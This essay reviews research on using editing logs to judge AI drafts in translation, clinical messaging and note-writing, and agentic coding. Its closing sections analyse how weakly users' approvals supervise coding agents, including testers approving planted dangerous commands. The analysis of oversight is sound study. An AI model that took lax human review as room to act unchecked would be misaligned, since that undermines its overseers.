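The longest-running research on the choice between editing and rewriting comes from translation, where correcting machine output is called post-editing. Translators often report that a sentence with too many problems is easier to translate from scratch, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019).

In 2001 the translation scholar Krings divided the effort of post-editing into temporal effort (the time it takes), technical effort (the typing and deleting) and cognitive effort (the thinking). *The assistance role of LLMs and NMT in student translators’ Chinese–English post-editing* (Shao and Zhu, 2025) measured these by the length of the task, the number of keyboard events and the total length of pauses of at least one second, respectively. *Time Is Effort* (2025) recounts that other researchers have estimated cognitive effort by tracking where translators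 look or by asking them to think aloud. A translator who spends a minute checking a medical term and then leaves it alone has spent time and thought without making any edit.

The usual measure of technical effort is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the machine's sentence into the translator's final version, divided by the number of words in the final version. An edit is inserting, deleting or replacing a single word, or moving a sequence of words (Turchi and Negri, 2014, *Automatic Annotation of Machine Translation Datasets with Binary Quality Judgements*).

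Suppose the machine writes "The doctor has yesterday cancelled the appointment" and the translator changes this to "The doctor cancelled the appointment yesterday". That takes two edits, deleting "has" and moving "yesterday", and the final sentence has six words, so HTER is 2/6, or 0.33. Now suppose the machine writes "You should take these tablets with milk" when the correct translation is "You should not take these tablets with milk". The translator makes one edit, inserting "not", and the final sentence has eight words, so HTER is 1/8, or about 0.13. That is less than half the first score, even though the second error is dangerous and the first is only clumsy.

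HTER also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares how translators and language technology specialists corrected machine translations of specialised texts. The specialists' average HTER was more than 10 percentage points higher, perhaps because the two groups understood the job differently.

An average HTER may also leave out the worst drafts. *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024) applies the measure to machine-written dialogues, but only to lines that the editor changed and kept, so deleted lines do not count. In one part of the collection, the editor changed 9 percent of the lines, with an HTER of 0.62. In another, the editor changed 29 percent, with an HTER of 0.36. The first part looks better by the share of lines changed but worse by HTER.

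Studies that log keystrokes and times show how much the benefit of a draft varies. In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professional translators translated the same English documents into six languages. Correcting machine output was consistently faster than translating from scratch, but the time saved differed widely between languages and between the two translation systems. Translators also differed greatly in how many sentences they accepted unchanged. Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) tracked the eyes of 25 professionals and 27 students as they corrected translations from English into Spanish, and found no significant difference in editing time between the groups.

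The largest study, *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023), used a translation company's records to analyse 90 million words that 879 translators had produced over two and a half years. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but not always. Edit distance correlated too weakly with speed to substitute for it.

### The point at which translators start again

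Some researchers have looked for an edit distance beyond which a translator is in effect rewriting. Under one set of guidelines for translators rating machine output, a sentence needed a new translation if more than 70 percent of it needed editing. Turchi, Negri and Federico (2013), in *Coping with the Subjectivity of Human Judgements in MT Quality Estimation*, doubted that any such threshold could work. They argued that a sentence whose first 30 percent is correct may take less effort to edit than one in which half the words are correct but scattered. If so, editing time isn't proportional to the share of the text that needs changing, contrary to the assumption in the doctor example.

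The researchers looked for the point where editing becomes rewriting in 1,832 news sentences machine-translated from English into Spanish. Each sentence also had a translator's correction of the machine's version and a separate translation by someone who had not worked from it. They trained a program to tell corrections from separate translations using 22 measures of resemblance to the machine's version, such as HTER and the number of words in common. The program classed 438 of the corrections, or 24 percent, as separate translations. The translators had apparently kept so little of the machine's version that they had in effect translated these sentences from scratch. These rewrites began at an HTER of about 0.4, and a cutoff of 0.7 would have identified only 46 sentences.

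In the doctor example, a take-over point of 40 percent would mean that changing a whole draft takes two and a half times as long as writing a new reply. But Turchi and colleagues compared texts, so their result doesn't show that the 438 rewrites saved anyone time. A translator could also have produced a very different sentence through many small corrections.

A threshold from one setting may not apply in another either. Turchi and Negri used the same method on three collections. It classed 19 percent of corrections as rewrites when online crowd workers corrected English translations of French news, 27 percent in an enlarged version of the Spanish collection, and 46 percent when professionals corrected Italian translations of legal texts in their normal working conditions. The languages, subjects and translators all differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

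### Translators and language models

Most of these studies used older translation software. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or without one. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators worked 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. So across many people and tasks, working time did reflect how good the AI was. But the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, much as the slower writer in the doctor example gains more from the same draft.

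Zhong, Wang and Tian (2024) recorded the eye movements and keystrokes of 30 people editing Chinese–English translations. The participants edited ChatGPT's translations faster than those of conventional neural translation software, with less typing and less mental effort, and the quality was higher. However, ChatGPT's translations had a marked problem with omissions. A translator can easily overlook a missing phrase, because the text reads smoothly without it.

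In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked eight professional translators to correct Dutch translations by a language model. An independent translator found more errors in the model's translations of news than in its translations of biomedical texts. The participants' ratings of the drafts didn't differ significantly between the two subjects, but their effort did. They spent 69 seconds and 54 keystrokes on each news sentence, compared with 53 seconds and 39 keystrokes on each biomedical one. This suggests that effort can reveal a weakness that reviewers are hardly aware of. The evidence is modest, because the timer ran only while a sentence was open for editing, and speed over whole texts was almost the same for both subjects.

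Factors other than the draft can also affect editing time. In *QE4PE* (2025), 42 professional translators corrected machine translations into Italian and Dutch, some with likely errors highlighted. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who used highlights worked more slowly with them than without them, and some took twice as long.

Editing times can be similar even when the quality of the results differs. Shao and Zhu gave 30 translation students machine-translated drafts to correct using either DeepL (a conventional translation tool) or one of two chatbots. Editing time did not differ significantly between the tools, but students who used a chatbot left fewer errors.

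### Researchers editing abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) compared how people edit AI and human writing. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit the abstracts of 45 published papers, and analysed the work of 297. Some participants received the original abstracts, and others versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the papers. Each person edited three abstracts, and earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one randomly chosen abstract from the three.

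When participants didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed an average of 245 characters in the AI versions and 310 in the human ones. Reviewers accepted 71 percent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 percent of the edited human ones, not a significant difference. Participants edited the human abstracts more even though these had already appeared at leading conferences. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but the instruction to edit, the bonus and personal taste presumably account for many of them.

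When Hazra and colleagues separated differences between authors from differences between abstracts, the abstracts explained practically none of the variation in how much people edited. Unless the abstracts were all about equally good, this suggests that edit distance does not measure the quality of a draft. Participants also edited less when they knew that a human had written the abstract, changing 248 characters instead of 310, although the texts were the same. Unlike participants on average, those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones.

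*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 869 keystroke logs from the same experiment. It divided about 236,000 edits into 3,941 bursts, with a new burst starting when a participant paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. The median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, and the median burst lasted 16 seconds. Participants apparently spent much of their time reading and thinking, which edit distance does not measure.

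Da Silva and colleagues also scored the text before and after each burst on 25 automatic measures of style. The weakest passages improved most, and the strongest tended to get worse. This fits with editors repairing weak passages, but chance would produce some of this pattern, because a passage with an unusually low score tends to score closer to average after almost any change.

Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones but were less coherent as a whole. Editing made them more concise but less clear about who does what, which had been one of their strengths. Their coherence did not change significantly, so anyone who used these edits to find the AI's weaknesses would have missed the main one. The participants may not have noticed the poor coherence, or may have found it too laborious to fix. Those with at least a master's degree did less restructuring when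 they knew an AI had written the abstract, and replaced words and phrases instead.

### Errors that take no time

An error that a reviewer overlooks adds nothing to the editing time. In the doctor example, reading and fully correcting a draft with 40 percent to change takes 8 minutes. A doctor who notices only half of the errors finishes in 5 minutes, as long as a careful doctor needs for a draft with 20 percent to change. The two doctors have the same editing time and edit distance, so researchers cannot tell from these measures which one left errors behind.

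Van Tellingen and colleagues planted two critical errors in each text, such as a serious mistranslation or a missing negation, which let them measure what their translators overlooked. The translators fixed 62.5 percent of these errors in ordinary editing, about 90 percent when the screen highlighted likely errors, and 84 percent when it also suggested corrections. Their speed did not differ significantly between these conditions, so nobody could have told from the timings that the translators left more than a third of the critical errors unfixed in ordinary editing.

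The percentages are rough because each condition had only 32 cases (eight translators, two texts each, two errors per text). Highlights would also help less in practice, because the software missed five or six of the 16 planted errors and the researchers highlighted those by hand. But the translators were experienced, typically with more than ten years of work behind them, and they had the English original and no time limit. Five of the eight said afterwards that the highlights had made no difference to the errors they found.

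## Logs from clinics: patient replies and visit notes

Many clinicians now receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages and of visit notes. The record system usually stores both the draft and the final text, so researchers can study thousands of ordinary decisions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. The live trials often used OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Clinicians in these trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used.

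### Several use rates from one hospital

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the Dutch hospital from March to June 2024, with GPT-4 writing the drafts. The clinicians sent 919 replies, starting 529 (58 percent) from the draft and the rest from a blank reply. Of the 529, only 227 (43 percent) kept more than a tenth of the draft, as measured by BLEU-1, a word-overlap score. The hospital's use rate is therefore 58 percent if starting from the draft counts as use, or about 25 percent if the reply must also keep more than a tenth of it.

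Even the 25 percent depends on the choice of score. The 302 replies below the cutoff had a median overlap with the draft of 1 percent on BLEU-1 but 58 percent on ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words. Replies begun from a blank page scored 16 percent on ROUGE-1. Clinicians may therefore have borrowed a good deal from the draft in some of the 302 replies, even though the cutoff counts those drafts as discarded. The study also gives a percentage of "words adjusted", but this measures only the difference in length between the draft and the reply, so a doctor who replaced every word but kept the length the same would score zero.

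The rates varied widely between specialties. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Of those, kept over a tenth | Kept over a tenth, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 95 | 93% | 43% | 40% |
| Nephrology (kidneys) | 68 | 44% | 67% | 29% |
| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 27% | 19% |
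| Rheumatology and immunology | 240 | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Oncology | 70 | 21% | 53% | 11% |

Gynaecologists started from the draft more often than nephrologists did, but kept a substantial part of it less often. Every specialty used the same prompts, which may have suited neurology but not oncology. The differences could also come from individual clinicians, since each specialty had only about seven on average and one or two enthusiasts could have determined a specialty's rate.

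The clinicians saved hardly any time. When they kept more than a tenth of the draft, replies took a median of 153 seconds in total, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch. Clinicians who kept the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds longer before they started, presumably reading it. Those who started from a draft and removed nearly all of it took 171 seconds.

### Whose replies count

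Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 clinicians at Stanford over five weeks in July and August 2023. GPT-4 also wrote the drafts in this study. A draft counted as used when the clinician clicked "Start with Draft". Average use was 20 percent, ranging from 11 percent among four primary care nurses to 44 percent among eight clinical pharmacists.

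The 20 percent is an average of the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 200. Dividing the total number of drafts used by the total number offered gives about 14 percent. For the physicians and advanced practitioners in gastroenterology, who each answered few messages, the two methods give 24 and 9 percent.

Individual clinicians' rates of using drafts had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, which is more than the average rate. Differences between the five combinations of role and specialty account for only about 7 percent of the variance, according to a rough calculation from Garcia and colleagues' group means and standard deviations. The rest comes from differences between clinicians in the same group. Chance must explain part of that, since a clinician with three messages can easily have a rate of 0 or 67 percent.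 But role and specialty were evidently poor predictors of how often a clinician would use a draft.

The Stanford rates also leave out a quarter of the replies, because the clinicians had no draft. The system skipped these messages mostly because they had an attachment, were not in English, or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. The use rates therefore can't show how well GPT-4 would have handled these messages.

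*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the logs included more than 55,000 messages, and staff clicked "Start with Draft" 19.4 percent of the times they saw a draft. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. If the 19.4 percent refers only to answered messages, staff used about 4 percent of all drafts.

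Use of AI drafts in New York rose from 12 to 20 percent, particularly among physicians, after the hospital refined its prompts. The better prompts are a plausible cause, though staff also had months to get used to the tool. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, so the same prompt change could raise use in one group and lower it in the other.

A similar trial had a different result. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Afshar and colleagues in which 27 physicians used 17.5 percent of GPT-4's drafts. After the researchers improved the prompts, the physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use more of them, so a use rate can miss an improvement that users notice. Use rose to 35.8 percent after 17 nurses joined the trial. The nurses may have answered easier messages or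 been more willing to start from a draft, but anyone who saw only the rate might have concluded that the AI had become twice as good.

These clicks carry some information about draft quality. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), researchers ran an automated error checker on 1,570 drafts, 132 of which clinicians had used. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one. But it found only 989 errors in the 1,438 unused drafts, so at least 449 of them had no detectable error. Clinicians passed over those drafts for other reasons, or for faults the checker missed.

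### Drafts compared with replies written without AI

Clinicians who start from a draft may keep wording they would not have chosen on their own. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. Their hospital system did not allow them to use their models for live messages, so nobody in the study edited a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives a different impression because it describes research on a portal where AI drafts the physicians' responses.

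The researchers started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, dating from 2020 to 2024. They used most of these to train models, and built three test sets with a total of 700 messages. Some of the test replies were ones that clinicians had actually sent, while clinicians wrote the others for the study with ample time. A language model trained as a judge then went through each clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the AI's draft. Let *M* be the number of the clinician's sentences with a match, *A* the number the clinician would have to add, and *D* the number of leftover sentences in the draft that the clinician would have to delete. The score is

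2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

Suppose a clinician wrote four sentences, the draft has six, and one sentence matches. Then *M* is 1, *A* is 3 and *D* is 5, so the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

On the 100 messages that the researchers could share with commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.26, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25. Both models date from 2025. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26 percent. This seems generous, because a score of 0.2 need not mean a saving of 20 percent. In the example, a clinician working alone writes four sentences, while one with the draft writes three and deletes five.

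The researchers also used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, and this scored 0.24. By this measure, a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best AI draft. If competent clinicians differ that much, heavy editing alone is poor evidence that a draft is inadequate. This comparison included only one physician and two nurses, who answered the same 40 messages.

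But some differences between the AI drafts and the clinicians' replies had a clear direction. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while three smaller open models with only basic instructions did so in 2 percent of their drafts. Those models gave instructions for treatment or tests in 82 percent of drafts, compared with 19 percent of the clinicians' replies. When the prompt described the elements of a good reply, the models asked about symptoms in 26 percent of drafts, so they were evidently able to ask and had mostly lacked the instruction to do so.

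According to Dartmouth, co-author Tim Burdick guesses that clinicians will benefit substantially only once they edit less than 30 percent of a message. That threshold is lower than the 53 percent break-even point for the faster writer in the earlier example, as one might expect if "substantial" means more than breaking even.

### Visit notes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 volunteer doctors produced 7,545 notes this way in July and August 2024. The doctors changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words per note and left 14.9 percent of notes untouched.

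These two figures cover only 960 of the 7,545 notes, because technical problems kept the researchers from getting the rest of the data from the vendor. Family and internal medicine supplied 97 percent of the measured notes, while dermatology, gynaecology and endocrinology supplied none.

The vendor also supplied an average for most of the individual physicians, who all used the same scribe. These averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of words changed. Medians by specialty varied less, from 8.3 percent in family medicine to 34.4 percent in otolaryngology, though the otolaryngology figure comes from just 21 notes. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because the extremes among about thirty physicians will usually lie further apart than the extremes among four specialties.

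The physicians also rated 356 drafts, taking off marks for omitted, invented or misplaced details and for bias. The otolaryngologists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, although their specialty had the highest median share of words changed. The scribe's work in otolaryngology would therefore rank last among the specialties by edit distance but first by the doctors' ratings. However, only three otolaryngologists took part, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones whose edits were measured.

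Across all specialties, 68 percent of the rated drafts got full marks. Suppose that those drafts were adequate, that the rated drafts were typical of the measured ones, and that every untouched note was adequate. Out of every 100 drafts, physicians would then have left about 15 of the 68 adequate ones alone and changed the other 53, a needless-change rate of at least 78 percent if any altered word counts as a change. Many of these edits presumably concerned wording or format. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they shortened drafts and made them sound more professional.

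The choice of measure matters as much for notes as for replies. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 notes. They deleted only about 5 percent of the 44,589 words it wrote, for a survival rate of about 95 percent. But they also added 18,140 words, equal to 41 percent of the drafts' length, and a survival rate doesn't measure what a draft left out.

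That limitation also applies to the largest recent figure. *KnowBench* (2026), a paper on the company Knowtex's scribe, covers more than a million signed notes and reports that clinicians kept at least 95.7 percent of the drafted text. The scribe learns from each clinician's earlier notes and edits, and draws on what the clinician approved at the patient's previous visit. High retention may therefore reflect skilful drafting, imitation of the clinician's own writing, or old text that the clinician did not reread.

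### Heavy editors and untouched drafts

The UC Davis trial had too few physicians to compare habits across specialties. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 241 clinicians at UC Irvine who used the scribe Abridge between December 2023 and April 2025. The researchers compared 71,173 note sections before and after editing, counting everyday and clinical terms from a dictionary. They then sorted the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections into three groups by how they edited.

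| Group | Clinicians | Average change in everyday terms per section | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| Heavy editors | 28 | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | about 0 | 100% |

The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of specialties (p = 0.083). Cho and colleagues conclude that individual style and tolerance of risk matter more than specialty, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, since the test was not far from significance. The researchers also set the number of groups at three in advance, so that number is not a finding. A clinician with long notes can remove more terms without editing a larger share of the text.

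Editing also varied by task. Clinicians removed a net 14.2 everyday terms per section from the patient's history and only 1.7 from the physical examination, a ratio of about eight, similar to that between heavy and moderate editors. However, they deleted a larger share of the draft's everyday terms from examinations (59.4 percent) than from histories (43.5 percent). A manager comparing the two sections would judge the history weaker by the net count and the examination weaker by the percentage.

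*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* covers many more drafts. It reports how often nurses in Taiwan revised AI summaries for the next shift, from October to December 2024. At one hospital, nurses revised 67 to 68 percent of drafts on the day shift and 80 to 86 percent on the overnight shift. At another, the rate on the night shift fell from 80 percent in October to about 60 percent in November, while the rate on the day shift rose from 51 to about 62 percent. A change in the AI alone is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so different patients, staff or working habits are more likely explanations.

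Clinicians also decide whether to use an AI scribe for a visit. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a survey of 264 clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Of these, 35 percent said they used AI drafts in under a quarter of their visits, and 31 percent in at least three-quarters. Frequent users therefore supply most of the notes in such logs, and they may like the drafts more than other clinicians do or have visits that are easier to document.

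Drafts can also drop out later, before a clinician signs the note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers a network of emergency departments in 2024 and 2025, reports that only 166 of 329 clinicians used the AI scribe. They began 17,780 recordings, of which 13,400 led to a signed AI note. A study that measures edits only in signed notes would miss the other quarter of recordings, which may include the worst drafts.

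### Comparisons that separate the reviewer from the AI

When clinicians differ this much, even comparing types of message can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each answer 100 messages, but the lenient one gets mostly messages about new symptoms and the strict one gets mostly refill requests.

| Drafts used | Lenient doctor | Strict doctor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
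| Refill requests | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| New symptoms | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Each doctor used the refill drafts more often than the symptom drafts, by 10 percentage points. But the AI looks better at replying to new symptoms in the combined rates, because the lenient doctor received most of the symptom messages.

Comparing each clinician's rates across message types largely removes this distortion. A doctor who rewrites every draft to suit a personal style does so for both refills and symptoms, so the habit has little effect on the difference between the two rates. But clinicians may also catch errors more often in one type of message than the other, and measuring that would still require a blind audit of each type.

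Another approach is to change the model or the prompt while keeping the task and the reviewers the same. The New York study nearly did this, but its rates before and after the new prompts come from different months. Afshar and colleagues' trial shows why the reviewers must stay the same, since adding nurses raised the use rate when new prompts had not. A hospital could avoid both problems by running the old and new versions during the same weeks and choosing at random which one drafts each reply. The same clinicians would then judge both versions on similar messages, without knowing which was which.

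*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared draft replies to the same 51 messages from cancer patients. The drafts came from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, and from two models that the hospital managed itself. Clinicians rated the hospital's models higher for quality and thought their drafts would need less editing. The differences were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. If the hospital switched to its own models and its doctors then edited less, that might be mainly because the drafts were more complete and empathetic, with a smaller gain in medical accuracy.

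## Logs from software work: code kept, agents interrupted, changes approved

Early AI coding tools, such as the version of GitHub Copilot that Ziegler and colleagues studied, only suggested code as a programmer typed. Reading a suggestion took seconds and rejecting it took almost no effort, so an acceptance rate at least counted one kind of decision.

The user gives a coding agent a goal, and the agent carries out the whole task by reading files, editing them and running commands. The user can reject the agent's plan, refuse a command, interrupt, ask for a correction, delete some of the code or give up on the session. A colleague may then review the finished change. Each choice leaves its own record, and a user who approves every command may still delete half the code.

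### Code that people keep

By September 2026, SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection, held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. Developers contribute by installing a logging tool, made by the company Entire, that links each session to its commits, the saved versions of the project. To trace who wrote each line, the researchers replay the agent's edits in order, compare the file before and after each edit, and label every new line as the agent's. Then they check which of those lines are in the commit.

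SWE-chat's overall figure of 59.4 percent is the surviving share of everything the agents wrote, so it falls both when users delete work and when they send it back. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them after the user complains. It has now written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the user deletes 30 and commits the rest, the surviving 70 lines are 70 percent of what the agent finally delivered, but only 58 percent of everything it wrote.

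Users left 29.8 percent of the agents' lines out of their commits. The agents overwrote most of the remaining 11 percent, usually because a user had asked them to redo something. By a rough calculation from these figures, users rewrote less than 3 percent of the lines by hand. Doctors edited nearly every draft they used, but these programmers mostly kept a line, deleted it or sent it back, which left little editing for edit distance to measure.

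Deleted code rarely came back in another form. In 92 of the 100 deletions the researchers inspected, they found no trace of the deleted code in the commit. But a deletion doesn't necessarily mean the code was wrong. An agent may write a temporary script to test its own work, and a careful user would leave it out of the commit.

The clearest takeovers are missing from SWE-chat because a session's log never reaches the repository if the user throws away everything the agent did. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If users had thrown away everything in 20 percent of all sessions, and those sessions scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

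The share of surviving code also rose quickly, from 44.3 percent in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, to 15 points higher in September. The agents probably improved, but the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fell from 85 to 69 percent. Different users and different agents could account for much of the rise.

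Code can also last for years after a commit without anyone having judged it good, simply because nobody opens the file. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests, which are changes proposed to a project's maintainers. People were about 17 percent less likely to change an agent's line than a human's line of the same age in the same projects, which contradicts industry reports that AI code is disposable. However, a file's size and recent history predicted changes to the agents' code better than the code itself did. The comparison with human code also depended on the agent, the date of the merge and the method of calculation. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same team, re-examined the effect of such choices.

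### Better code or less scrutiny

In 41 percent of SWE-chat sessions the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code, a practice programmers call vibe coding. Users kept 65.0 percent of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9 percent in sessions where the user and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the agent's output may have been closer to what users wanted, or that users may have scrutinised it less.

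They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of security weakness, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when users and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. If users had kept more lines because the code was better, it would probably have had fewer weaknesses, so the data favour the explanation that users looked less closely.

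These results don't settle the question. A third of the weaknesses came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside components in their automated workflows. Vibe coders may also build different kinds of software, and code can do exactly what the user asked and still be insecure. Some of the gap in code survival may follow from the definition of vibe coding. A user who writes 2 percent of the committed lines by hand moves the session into the shared group, so the vibe-coding group excludes most people who work closely on the code.

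Vibe coders objected to the agent's work after roughly 46 percent of prompts, about as often as other users. They may have been judging the running program rather than the code. User interface work was one of two topics with the highest rate of objection, 74 percent of prompts; the other came mostly from Entire's own repository. A misplaced button is visible at once, but a missing security check usually isn't visible at all. A high rate of objection can therefore reflect how easy faults are to see as well as how common they are.

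### Objections in successful sessions

Users resisted or redirected the agent in 50.2 percent of turns if interruptions are counted along with these objections. A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Yet the model that rated the sessions gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50 out of 100. Most users who corrected an agent evidently still got a good part of what they wanted, so the fact that users resisted or redirected the agent in half of all turns does not mean that half of all tasks were beyond the agents' competence.

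The count also includes messages in which users supplied missing context or changed their requirements partway through. In those cases, the agent may have done what the original instruction asked. The count is also approximate, because a language model sorted the messages and its labels matched human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases.

A Stanford lab that studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 reached a similar view in early results published by Anthropic. It found that friction was common but often productive. Seeing Claude's attempt showed people where their request had been unclear, and they then asked for something better. People also usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word, even though they had set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations.

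### Experienced users

Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

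Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. A newcomer who approves every action can object when the agent asks for permission, so they have little reason to interrupt. Someone who has switched approvals off can stop an action only by interrupting. If that is right, some of the added interruptions are objections that users would previously have made by refusing permission, and neither rate alone measures how closely people watch.

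People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusual. They may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, and Anthropic found that users interrupt more often as tasks get more complex.

In requests from other companies' agents that use Claude through Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people stepped in mainly where the AI was weak. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks.

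Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is probably better evidence about the agent than the comparison of new and experienced customers, because the users all worked for one company. But the staff also had four more months of practice, and the average covers all their sessions, not just the hard ones.

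### Planning, execution and giving up

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who leaves execution to the agent may have no opinion about a particular line, so an unchanged line is weak evidence that the user approved of it.

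The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. An accountant new to programming could count as an expert when automating a bookkeeping procedure. Sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 percent of the time for users rated intermediate or higher.

When sessions ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user, novices abandoned 19 percent of them, while all other groups abandoned 5 to 7 percent. A session counted as abandoned if the attempt failed and the agent wrote no code. These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, and with users from the same broad type of occupation. Judging the agent's competence by abandoned sessions would therefore make many more tasks appear beyond it if the users were novices.

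That would be partly correct, since novices probably give the agent less information to work with. But the same agent might have finished many of the abandoned tasks for a user who could see what had gone wrong. Moderate expertise was enough to make this difference, since intermediate users abandoned troubled sessions about as rarely as experts.

However, the ratings of expertise and success are not independent. A language model produced both ratings from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user who gives up in confusion may look like a novice partly because the session went badly.

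### Single commands and whole plans

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click without reading. The company published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in that interpretation.

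SWE-chat confirms that people intervene at the planning stage. Presenting a plan was the agent's last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted, although it made up only 0.1 percent of all actions.

The 97 percent approval rate could mean that nearly all commands are safe or that users don't read them closely. A careful user would always approve a command that only lists the files in a folder, for example. By the acceptance formula, the rate fits careful users and very safe commands, but it fits users who stop only 3 percent of dangerous commands equally well. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their requests, which supports the explanation that users don't read closely.

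The approval rate also covers only the actions that people are still asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Exempting routine commands should make the remaining requests riskier on average, and the least patient users presumably no longer see many requests. Both effects should lower the approval rate, but it was still 97 percent.

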